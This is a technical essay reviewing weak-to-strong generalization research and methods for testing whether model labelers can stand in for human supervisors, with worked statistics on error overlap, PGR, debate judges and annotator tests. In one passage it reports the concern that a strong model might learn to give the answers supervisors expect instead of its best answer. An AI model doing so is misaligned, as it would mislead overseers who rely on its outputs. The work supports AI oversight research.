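According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, a model that agrees unusually often with labels identified as wrong may have trained on the benchmark. But the model may instead have made the same mistakes as the annotators without seeing their labels. Newly written items can separate the two explanations, because a model can't have memorized labels that didn't exist when it was trained.

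## What does the overlap imply for experiments in which a model plays the human supervisor?

Error overlap compares supervisors' labels, but a weak-to-strong experiment measures the accuracy of the student, the more capable model trained on those labels. Two supervisors that make equally many errors can produce very different students, because a student may copy some kinds of error and ignore others. A model that stands in for a human supervisor should therefore make errors that affect the student as a person's errors would, which isn't quite the same as making errors on the same items.

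### Errors that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues call the share of the gap that the student closes the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on reference labels.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues worried that using small models as supervisors would make performance gap recovered (PGR) look too high. A future model that has learned from large amounts of human text will probably be good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. When people supervise it, it might learn to give the answer they would give instead of its own best answer. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting small models. In the experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded them for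 matching every label.

The students must have copied some of the supervisor's errors, because their rate of agreement with it was often higher than its accuracy. On language tasks, stopping each training run at the student's most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. Finding that point takes reference labels, so this isn't a usable method, but it shows how much accuracy the students lost by continuing to fit the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding students for confident answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students trained this way copied fewer errors.

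To test the effect of error type directly, they built artificial supervisors for a set of science questions. The first supervisor was a weighted sum of some of the features that a mid-sized model computes from each question. The student had access to all the features, so it could copy this supervisor exactly. For the second, they randomly flipped reference labels until the accuracy matched the first supervisor's. For the third, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor of the first kind with 300 features.

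| Supervisor's errors | What the student learned | Consequence for PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to imitate | Most of the errors | Little of the gap recovered |
| Random | The task, with few of the errors | Much of the gap recovered |
| A mixture | The imitable errors but not the random ones | Only the loss from random errors recovered |

The researchers reported accuracy and agreement for this test, not PGR, so the last column gives only the direction of the effect.

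PGR can mislead when the supervisor's labels contain both systematic and random mistakes. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is right on 75% of items, random flips lower the accuracy of its labels to 65%, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets back to 75% by undoing only the flips has a PGR of 10/25, or 40%, without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

In a second test, Burns and colleagues created several sets of wrong labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. In each set, they flipped the labels of a different group of items: random items, the longest, the shortest, those a strong model was least confident about, or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between sets. Students quickly learned to mislabel the longest items, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

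In a third test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question and asking the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the reward for confident answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Real human errors probably fall between random flips and a stated answer. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compares human labeling mistakes with artificial noise. The human mistakes had a lower loss, a penalty that is high when a model finds a label improbable. This suggests that human errors are easier for a language model to learn than random ones. But Burns and colleagues worry that human errors are easier to learn than a small model's errors, which this comparison doesn't include.

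### Misfit to the weak labels

A theorem makes the connection between copying and improvement exact in a simple case. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, in which the labels are numbers and the error is the average squared difference from the true value. They call the trained student's error on the supervisor's labels its misfit, and show that:

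student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the supervisor's labels.

Suppose a supervisor scores texts for quality, and half of the texts are long. It adds 1 point to every long text's score and subtracts 1 point from every short one's. It also adds or subtracts 2 points in a way that the text doesn't predict. If the two errors are unrelated, the supervisor's average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A student that can represent quality and length will learn the length bias but can't fit the unpredictable part. Its average squared difference from the supervisor's scores (its misfit) is 4, and from the true quality (its error) is 1. If the length bias is 2 points and the unpredictable part is 1 point, the supervisor's error is still 5, but the student's misfit is 1 and its error is 4.

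The theorem has three main conditions:

- The student finds the function that fits the supervisor's labels best, as measured by squared error.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, one that contains every weighted average of its members. All weighted sums of a fixed list of features form such a set.
- One function in the set is exactly right.

The proof is geometric. The supervisor is a point outside the set, the student is the nearest point inside it, and the truth is another point inside it. The angle at the student's point is at least a right angle, so the squared distances from the student to the supervisor and to the truth add up to no more than the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers limited data and a student that can only come close to the truth. It adds error terms to the inequality, which shrink as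 the data grow and the student's best function gets closer to the truth.

Researchers can measure misfit without reference labels, but if the student can't represent the truth, misfit alone doesn't show whether the student has improved on the supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two possible truths that are compatible with the same supervisors and the same trained students. For one supervisor, the misfit is 1 under both truths, but the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other.

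Li and Cai also show why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. In another of their examples, the supervisor's squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 6 if it can represent the larger part of the supervisor's error and 3 if it can't. These figures match the text-scoring example if we add 2 to each student's error for the mistakes it would make even with correct labels.

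Their results apply to students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. Fine-tuning all of GPT-4's weights on a classification task doesn't satisfy that condition, so we can use the mathematics to work out what to look for in a stand-in's errors, but not to predict PGR in such an experiment.

### Similarity between supervisor and student

Researchers can measure misfit only after they have trained the student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a measure that would predict the benefit before training. Their CAPA score extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

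For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives three options 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, their agreement is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.47. For questions with k options, the agreement expected by chance is:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

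Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), the same rescaling as in kappa.

The person and the model who were both right on 740 of 1,000 items and both wrong on 90 had accuracies of 80% and 85%. Suppose each item had four options, and they gave the same wrong answer on 54 of the 90 shared errors. If we give each chosen option a probability of 1, observed agreement is 0.794, expected agreement is 0.69 and CAPA is about 0.34. Error consistency is higher, at 0.41, because it also counts the other 36 shared errors as agreement, even though the answers differed. With two options, the two measures would be equal.

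Goel and colleagues trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiment. The students initially averaged 75.1% accuracy, below the supervisors' 79.2%, because the supervisors had already trained on the task. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average to 82.5%, while training on reference labels instead raised it to 86.3%. These averages imply a PGR of about 46%.

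Students improved more over their own starting accuracy on tasks where they had differed more from their supervisor before training. The correlation between similarity, as measured by CAPA, and this gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity therefore explains about 12% of the variation in gain that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. Even this part may have another cause, because the researchers didn't change a supervisor's similarity while holding everything else fixed.

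They also divided the test items by whether the weak supervisor and the student trained on reference labels were right. Where only that student was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most of the supervisor's errors on these items. Where only the supervisor was right, the student trained on its labels was still right 42.2% of the time. Students therefore learned some things from weak supervisors that they did not learn from reference labels. This means a model standing in for human supervisors should resemble people in what it gets right as well as what it gets wrong. For example, a small model that lacks a crowdworker's knowledge of local customs can't pass that knowledge on.

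Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. If more similar supervisors do produce smaller gains, using a recent model instead of an older one as the human stand-in could change an experiment's result, even if both resemble people equally. The comparison included no people, so it can't show whether human supervisors' similarity to their students would also change.

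### From overlap to a valid stand-in

Goel and colleagues' result seems at first to contradict Burns and colleagues' worry. On Shi and colleagues' oversight tasks, models' errors overlapped less with crowdworkers' errors than with other models' errors. If a strong model learns more from a supervisor whose errors differ from its own, as Goel and colleagues' result suggests, people might supervise it better than another model would. But they might be worse supervisors if human errors are easy to imitate, as Burns and colleagues worry.

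But CAPA measures how often the student already gives the supervisor's answers before training, while the worry about imitation is about how easily the student learns to give them. A student might label all long texts correctly before training, then quickly learn to mislabel them if its supervisor always does.

Models could probably learn where people fail, since Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found that simple probes, and even the words in a problem, predict which mathematics problems students find hard. On a two-label task, a student model that knew the right answer and could recognize items people find hard could reproduce the human error by choosing the other label. But no one has shown that this happens when models train on crowdworkers' labels.

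Suppose a person and a stand-in each label the same 1,000 items, with two possible labels, and each gets 200 wrong. They share 100 errors, so kappa is 0.375, close to the 0.39 between Sonnet and the committees. We then train a copy of the same student on each set of labels and test both copies on 1,000 new items of the same kinds. For simplicity, suppose a student trained on correct labels would make no errors.

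The student copies half of the shared errors from either supervisor, and so makes 50 errors on the new items. It also copies 90% of the person's other 100 errors, which are all on long texts, but only 10% of the stand-in's other errors, which are scattered. The first row of the table gives the result. In the second row, the two supervisors share only the 40 errors expected by chance, but the student copies 70% of each supervisor's errors.

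| | Student's errors, human labels | Student's errors, stand-in's labels | PGR, human labels | PGR, stand-in's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa 0.375, person's other errors easier to copy | 140 | 60 | 30% | 70% |
| Kappa 0, errors equally easy to copy | 140 | 140 | 30% | 30% |

The stand-in with more overlap gives a PGR that is 40 points too high, while the stand-in whose errors overlap only by chance gives the correct one. High overlap therefore supports a stand-in only if the errors it doesn't share with people are about as easy to copy as people's errors, and low overlap doesn't rule one out if its errors and people's are equally easy to copy. For instance, we can't infer from the near-zero kappa between journal editors and fine-tuned models how a student would respond to either.

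Overlap still limits how wrong a stand-in's result can be. In the first row, the supervisors share half their errors, so the two PGRs can't differ by more than 50 points if the student copies shared errors equally from both. With 180 shared errors, kappa would be about 0.88 and the largest possible difference would be 10 points. Very high overlap would therefore keep the error small, but the kappas that researchers have found between people and models are low enough to allow large errors.

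Even this limit depends on an assumption that can fail, because how easily a student copies an error depends on the supervisor's other labels. Suppose a person mislabels all 100 long texts in a dataset, and a stand-in mislabels a random 50 of them. The person shares every error the stand-in makes on long texts. But a student trained on the person's labels learns to mislabel long texts, while one trained on the stand-in's labels learns no such rule because half of those labels are correct.

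The oversight data suggest which unshared errors a student might copy. Sonnet accepted unsafe household tasks much more readily than the committees did, and a student could probably copy a general tendency to accept too much because it is a simple pattern. Crowdworkers' careless slips are more scattered, so a student should ignore many of them. On such tasks, a student might inherit more errors from Sonnet than from people, the reverse of what Burns and colleagues feared. But people's errors may also follow patterns that these counts don't reveal, so we can't settle the question without training a student on both.

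### Students trained on human and model labels

We know of no weak-to-strong experiment that trains the student on weak labels from people and uses independently verified answers to check whether it surpassed them. Burns and colleagues suggested such a check, with eight- or nine-year-old schoolchildren supervising a strong model, but left it to future work. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes a method that questions a weak supervisor several times to find and discount unreliable labels. Its limitations section leaves human labels to further research, because people's subjectivity and variability could cause problems that the method doesn't address. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still uses weak models to simulate human supervision.

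One task in the original experiment, ChatGPT reward modeling, can't represent human mistakes at all. The student learned to predict which replies people prefer, and human preferences were the reference labels, so every error by the small supervisor was a disagreement with the people who had supplied those labels. PGR was only about 10% on this task, but it measures how well a strong model recovers human preferences from a small model's imitation of them, not whether a strong model can surpass people who are wrong.

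The nearest comparison with real human labels is in Tao and Li's (2024) *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They trained OPT-125M, a very small language model from Meta, on some of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on either OPT-125M's labels or the human labels for those same pairs. The models trained on OPT-125M's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better.

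This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace crowdworkers, but it's weak evidence that OPT-125M can represent them. Because OPT-125M learned from crowdworkers, it may have reproduced their consistent errors while dropping their random slips, which would make it a less noisy teacher than they are. Tao and Li also scored the students' replies with a separate reward model and with GPT-4, not against verified answers. When OPT-125M disagreed with the human choice, its preferred reply was better nearly half the time, which suggests that many human labels were unreliable or that the choice was close. Two students could also receive similar average scores while making different mistakes.

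Model size mattered little in these tests. Students performed nearly equally well whether their supervisor was OPT-125M, a model ten times that size or Llama-3-8B, all trained on the human labels. GPT-4, which received only instructions, was sometimes a worse supervisor than OPT-125M. The source of a stand-in's training labels may therefore matter more than its general ability, at least for preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) follows the same design and trains the weak model on about 34,000 human labels, so its stand-in isn't independent of the human annotators either.

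*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compares label sources more closely, though not in a weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers trained small text classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers and two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers repeated each training run ten times with four types of classifier.

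The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hostile and non-hostile classes. F1 combines precision and recall. We averaged the published results over the four classifiers.

| Training labels | Crowdworkers | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 530, chosen by active learning | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.673 |
| 3,800 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| 24,774 | — | 0.750 | 0.735 |

In active learning, the classifier repeatedly selects the comments whose labels should help it most, which here were those it was least certain about. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of labels from crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 performed almost equally well, with or without active learning. Yet in the sample that both labeled, crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. Training therefore gave similar results despite considerable disagreement about individual labels.

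Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels also had a similar balance of errors to those trained on human labels. With human labels, classifiers wrongly flagged an average of 2.13 comments for each hostile comment they missed. The figure was 2.15 with GPT-5.2's labels but 3.23 with Qwen3.5's, so the balance depends on which model supplies the labels. The overall balance also hides faults in GPT-5.2's labels. For example, the share of border control comments that GPT-5.2 labeled hostile was 49 percentage points higher than the share people labeled hostile.

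Classifiers trained on model labels were more often confident when wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5 labels. This could matter in a weak-to-strong experiment, because a method that relies on the student's confident answers would work less well if more of the student's errors were confident. However, there were 24,774 model labels and only 3,800 human labels, so the extra training data may explain some of the difference.

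We can't tell from Hakimi and colleagues' experiment whether a strong student would copy human errors more readily. Their students were small classifiers, far less capable than GPT-5.2, and may be unable to represent patterns that a strong model would learn. They also scored the classifiers against the majority vote of crowdworkers, so a mistake that most crowdworkers made would count as a correct answer. Some comments that the classifiers got wrong under all three sources of labels were clearly ambiguous. One combined a familiar quotation about accepting people as they are with the German word for a "leading culture", and its sarcasm could have been aimed at either.

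### Supervisors who get help

In some oversight experiments, supervisors get help before giving a label, so a model standing in for them has to respond to that help as a person would. In debate, for example, two capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models as judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

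| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but gives weaker models no comparable gain in most settings. A researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of human supervisors would have found no benefit from debate, while one who used GPT-5.2 would have found a modest benefit.

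Similar errors before the debate would not have guaranteed similar responses to it. Suppose two judges are both wrong on the same 50 of 100 questions, so that kappa is 1. The first judge lacks the relevant facts, which the debate supplies. This judge corrects 20 answers and changes 4 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rises to 66%. The second judge holds firm beliefs and dismisses evidence against them. It corrects 5 answers and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy stays at 50%. Help can also change which errors people make, as it did when Shi and colleagues' crowdworkers saw Sonnet's suggestions.

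The unequal starting points considerably weaken the comparison between people and models. People could improve by up to 58.7 percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash by only 7.1. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash removed a larger share of their errors than people did, though Gemini's change could be due to chance.

Confusion would also affect the two groups differently. If the debates had led half of the judges to guess, human accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4's would have fallen from 85.3% to about 68%. If all the judges had guessed, human accuracy would have risen to 50%, a gain more than half as large as the actual one. The percentages fit 92 human judges, which gives their final accuracy a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The debates improved people's answers overall, but it's less certain that people ended up more accurate than chance.

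Carro and colleagues partly addressed the difference in starting accuracy by instructing models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. All five proprietary models then started between 50% and 54%. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant gains. The other three changed by less than 2 points. People's gain of 16.3 points was still the largest, so unequal starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference in gains. But the rule that weaker models don't benefit from debate no longer holds in this setting.

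Judges can also differ even when their average accuracy is the same. Claude Sonnet 4's starting accuracy of 52.3% was the average of 91.4% when its instructions gave it a true belief and 13.1% when they gave it a false one. After the debates, its accuracy with a false belief fell to 8.1%. A model in this condition may keep a wrong answer because its instructions tell it what to believe, while a person who gives the same answer may never have thought about the subject.

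## How would one test whether a model labeler can stand in for particular human supervisors?

Suppose a team wants a small model to represent crowdworkers who judge whether an AI assistant's messages are deceptive. The most direct test is to train one copy of a student model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on the small model's labels, then compare the two students. But a team that could afford human labels for every experiment wouldn't need a stand-in. It would make sense to compare the labels first, since that is cheaper and can rule out a poor stand-in, and to train students only if the labels look similar. We know of no study that has done both steps.

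### Items, people and accuracy

The items need answers that can be checked without relying on the model's or the supervisors' labels, because mistakes in the reference labels can hide shared errors or make it look as if there are shared errors when there are none. A program can check some answers, such as whether a reply stays under a word limit. Researchers know other answers because they built the item, for example by instructing an assistant to lie. The items should also be hard enough that people get a fair share of them wrong, since easy items leave few errors to compare.

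Each item then needs labels from several people in the population that the model will represent. For their error decomposition, Xu and colleagues wanted to remove random slips and leave only the errors caused by the task, so they recruited annotators who knew the subject, gave them a small sample and set no time limit. A test of a stand-in for hurried reviewers should include those slips. The people in the test should have the same training, instructions and time pressure as the real supervisors, and no more help from other models than those supervisors would have.

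The next step is to match the model's accuracy to the supervisors', for example by choosing a different size of model or stopping its training early. Accuracy should match on each kind of item as well as overall. If people are right on 80% of both short and long messages, a model that is right on 95% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones could have the same overall accuracy, but it would teach a student something quite different about long messages. The team should also check that the model answers "deceptive" about as often as people do. It should choose the model on one set of items and test it on another, because the closest match among many candidates will be close partly by chance.

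### How many items the comparison needs

In the 1,000-item example, the person and the model share 90 errors, or 9% of the items, compared with the 3% expected by chance. The standard error of the 9%, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples, is about 1 point, so a 95% interval runs from about 7% to 11%. With 100 items in the same proportions, the standard error is nearly 3 points and the interval runs from about 3% to 15%.

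If the errors were independent, fewer than one 100-item sample in 4,000 with these totals would contain nine or more shared errors. But nine shared errors are weak evidence of how large the overlap is, and a model can stand in for people only if its errors overlap with theirs about as much as people's errors overlap with each other's.

That comparison takes more data. In the version of the example with 200 hard items, error consistency (kappa) was 0.41 between the person and the model and 0.56 between two people. If we treat the two estimates as independent, a study with 1,000 items would detect this difference about 80% of the time, while a study with 100 items would detect it only about 15% of the time. A small study would therefore usually find no significant difference, and a careless reader might take that as proof that the model is a good stand-in.

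To show that the two kappas are close, the team has to decide in advance how large a difference it will tolerate, then check that the data rule out anything larger. By the same approximation, ruling out a difference of 0.1 would take about 2,000 items even if the true difference were zero. Extra labels on the same items help average out individual slips, but they don't make up for having too few items.

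### Wrong answers and trained students

For questions with more than two options, the team should also compare how often a person and the model choose the same wrong answer, when both are wrong, with how often two people do. This comparison uses only items that both labelers got wrong, so the samples shrink quickly. If the wrong answers match on 60% of 90 such items, the 95% margin is about 10 points in either direction. With nine items, it is about 32 points. On an ordered scale, the team can separate errors of one level from errors of two or more, as Xu and colleagues do, but it should compare these errors item by item instead of comparing overall rates.

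Finally, the team trains copies of the same student model on each set of labels for the same items and tests them on new items with verified answers. It should repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs. It would also help to split the people into two groups and train a student on each group's labels. If those two students differ by 3 points, a 3-point difference between a human-trained student and a model-trained one is no reason to reject the model labeler.

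Small errors in measured accuracy can become large errors in the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the supervisor is right on 80% of items and the ceiling is 100%, the gap is 20 points, and a 1-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 5 points. If the gap is 5 points, the same error changes PGR by 20 points.

The training step matters most because the overlap in errors doesn't determine how easily a student can learn them. However, the result applies only to the student tested, since a more capable one might learn patterns in the human errors that this one could not.

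### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to replace annotators, not simulate them, already have formal tests. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose, asks whether a model agrees with a group of annotators at least about as well as one of its own members does. It assumes that no verified answers are available. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 150 items, and works as follows:

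1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and those on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's rate exceeds the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
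4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.
5. Calculate the share of people for whom the result is still significant. The model passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the model matches the rest of the group better than Ana does on 10, Ana matches it better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the model's rate is 0.85 and Ana's is 0.90. The model beats Ana with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.002) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.16). The same labels could therefore pass if Ana counts as an expert and fail if she counts as a crowdworker.

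Calderon and colleagues ran trials with six models and ten datasets. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed the test without being shown any examples. Success depended heavily on the task. On images of skin lesions, for instance, the models passed the test for questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

A pass supports using the model as a replacement, given the chosen allowance and annotators, but it doesn't show that the model makes the same errors as the annotators. Suppose three people each get a random 20% of two-label items wrong, and a model gets everything right. If one person is left out, the model would match the other two at least as well as that person does on 99.2% of items, and that person would match them at least as well as the model does on 87.2%. The model would pass easily without making any of the errors a stand-in should make.

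A model that repeats the majority's mistakes would also pass. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest possible score, a rate of 1, if it always gives the group's majority answer. In this example, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of items, and such a model would make all the same mistakes. It would still score slightly higher than the model that makes no mistakes, which scores 0.992.

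*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and tests whether agreement in the mixed groups is at most a set margin below agreement in the all-human groups. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real settings. A model can also pass by agreeing with people more than they agree with each other, so passing this test doesn't establish that its errors resemble theirs either.

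### Testing for equal agreement

A test of equivalence is stricter in one respect, because a model can fail it by agreeing with people too much. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) base such a test on Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure that the political science study used. They calculate alpha for a group of people, then replace each person in turn with the model and recalculate it. They repeat this on many random samples of the items, using the same samples for the original and altered groups.

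The test then compares the average alpha with and without the model. Two one-sided t-tests check that the difference is smaller than a margin in either direction. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labeled the same items, multiplied by a fraction that sets how strict the test is. The model passes if both tests are significant.

GPT-4o mini passed the test for film ratings but failed it for judgements of whether political statements were true. The margins and alphas below are averages over ten runs.

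| | Film ratings | Truth of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the model's two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model failed on the political statements even though alpha barely changed, because the margin and the estimates varied too much between runs. The more serious problem is that random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin of 0.034. One person in a group of 43 has so little influence on alpha that a pass would have meant little. On the film ratings, random labels lowered alpha by more than the margin. The p-values there also tended to fall as the number of random samples grew, even though resampling adds no new data.

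A pass shows that replacing a person with the model leaves the group's overall agreement about the same. A model can pass even if it makes far fewer errors than the people. Suppose three people each mislabel 200 of 1,000 two-label items, and each pair shares 130 of those errors. Any two people then disagree on 140 items. Suppose the model makes only 60 errors, all on items that all three people mislabeled. It also disagrees with each person on 140 items, since it is right on 140 of that person's 200 errors. If the model's errors and each person's errors are evenly divided between the labels, replacing a person with the model doesn't change alpha, even though the model is 94% accurate and the people are 80% accurate.

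This is why the team needs verified answers and a match in accuracy. Suppose the model and each person make 200 errors on a two-label task. If the model disagrees with each person on 140 items, it must share 130 errors with each of them. Equal agreement and equal accuracy therefore imply equal overlap in errors when there are two labels. They don't when there are more, because two annotators who are both wrong can still disagree. Film ratings have no errors to match, because a rating records how much someone liked the film.

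### Repeated answers from one model

A team can't create a panel of supervisors by asking one model the same question ten times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), Zhang and Martinez tested what such repetition adds. They had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements.

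On the 150 items from the benchmark's balanced half, where about half of the answers were correct, the correlation between a model's judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. The effective number of independent judgements is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten judgements with a correlation of 0.93 are worth about 1.07 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.50 are worth only about 1.8. As the number of judgements grows, the effective number of independent judgements approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.50 even a thousand judgements would be worth no more than two independent ones.

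The usual statistical model of repeated labels assumes that they are independent once we know the correct answer. Zhang and Martinez used it to calculate 95% intervals for how often a language model accepts a wrong answer. The intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset. Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, allows the language model to be more likely to accept some items than others with the same correct answer. On the balanced items, its intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels 90% of the time.

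Repeating each question is still useful for measuring how erratic a model is, since it distinguishes items the model sometimes gets wrong from those it always gets wrong. But ten answers to each of 100 questions don't count as 1,000 items, and agreement among the model's own answers can't replace the baseline of agreement between humans.

### What agreement is worth when errors overlap

Researchers often use a model to check a person's labels and accept those on which the two agree. In the 1,000-item example with two labels, the person and the model agree on 830 items and are both wrong on 90 of them, so 10.8% of the accepted labels are wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 710 items and both be wrong on 30 of them, so 4.2% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

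The check still helps, because 20% of the person's original labels were wrong, compared with about 11% (90 of 830) of the accepted ones. But a researcher who assumed that the person and the model make mistakes independently would expect only about 35 mistakes among the accepted labels. A stand-in test would have the same problem if the team used a model to verify its reference labels.

More checks can make matters worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyze a sequence of reviewers who each support or reject a proposed label. Suppose that a shared bias favors the label, perhaps because it prefers the longer of two replies and the reviewers all tend to prefer longer replies. If the label is wrong, the probability that a reviewer supports it is:

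1 / (1 + e^(w − d))

Here w measures how well reviewers can tell right from wrong without the bias, and d measures the strength of the bias. When d is larger than w, reviewers support the wrong label more than half the time. Someone who treats the reviewers as independent adds w to the log-odds that the label is correct for each vote of support and subtracts w for each rejection. As more reviewers vote, the margin of support over rejection tends to grow, so confidence in the wrong label approaches 100%.

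With w = 1, an unbiased reviewer is right about 73% of the time. With d = 2, a biased reviewer supports the wrong label just as often. If we start from even odds and seven of ten reviewers support the label, the log-odds rise by 4 and our confidence in it reaches 98%.

A researcher who allows for the bias would stay less certain. With these values, a correct label without the bias and a wrong label with it produce the same pattern of votes, so no number of reviews can separate them. If the bias had a 25% chance of being present at the start, confidence in the label would settle at 75%. It rises from 50% only because many supporting votes rule out the possibility that the label is wrong and there is no bias. Yang and colleagues prove that a new label can distinguish the two remaining explanations if it comes from a source with a different balance of bias and reliability, whereas more reviews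 of the same kind can't. The proofs assume that the bias stays the same and that its strength is known, which is rarely true in practice.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published on that date, but they gave the reviewing models a background text that said September 22. Both a reviewer and a second model that supplied a new label then favored "supported", and the estimated probability that this wrong label was correct reached 0.756. A third model, which searched for evidence without seeing the background text, restored the correct label. Across 40 claims, their method made no errors and the version that assumed independence made one. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how much the method helps.

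Public records of judgements show that repeated agreement is better evidence in some cases than in others. On difficult pairs of replies from LLMBar, a dataset of human preferences, six later models supported a first model's wrong choices 68.5% of the time and its right choices 68.8% of the time, so their support seemed to be almost no evidence that a choice was right. But the first model was wrong on only 18 pairs, so the 68.5% could be off by about 9 to 22 points, depending on how strongly the later models' judgements were correlated.

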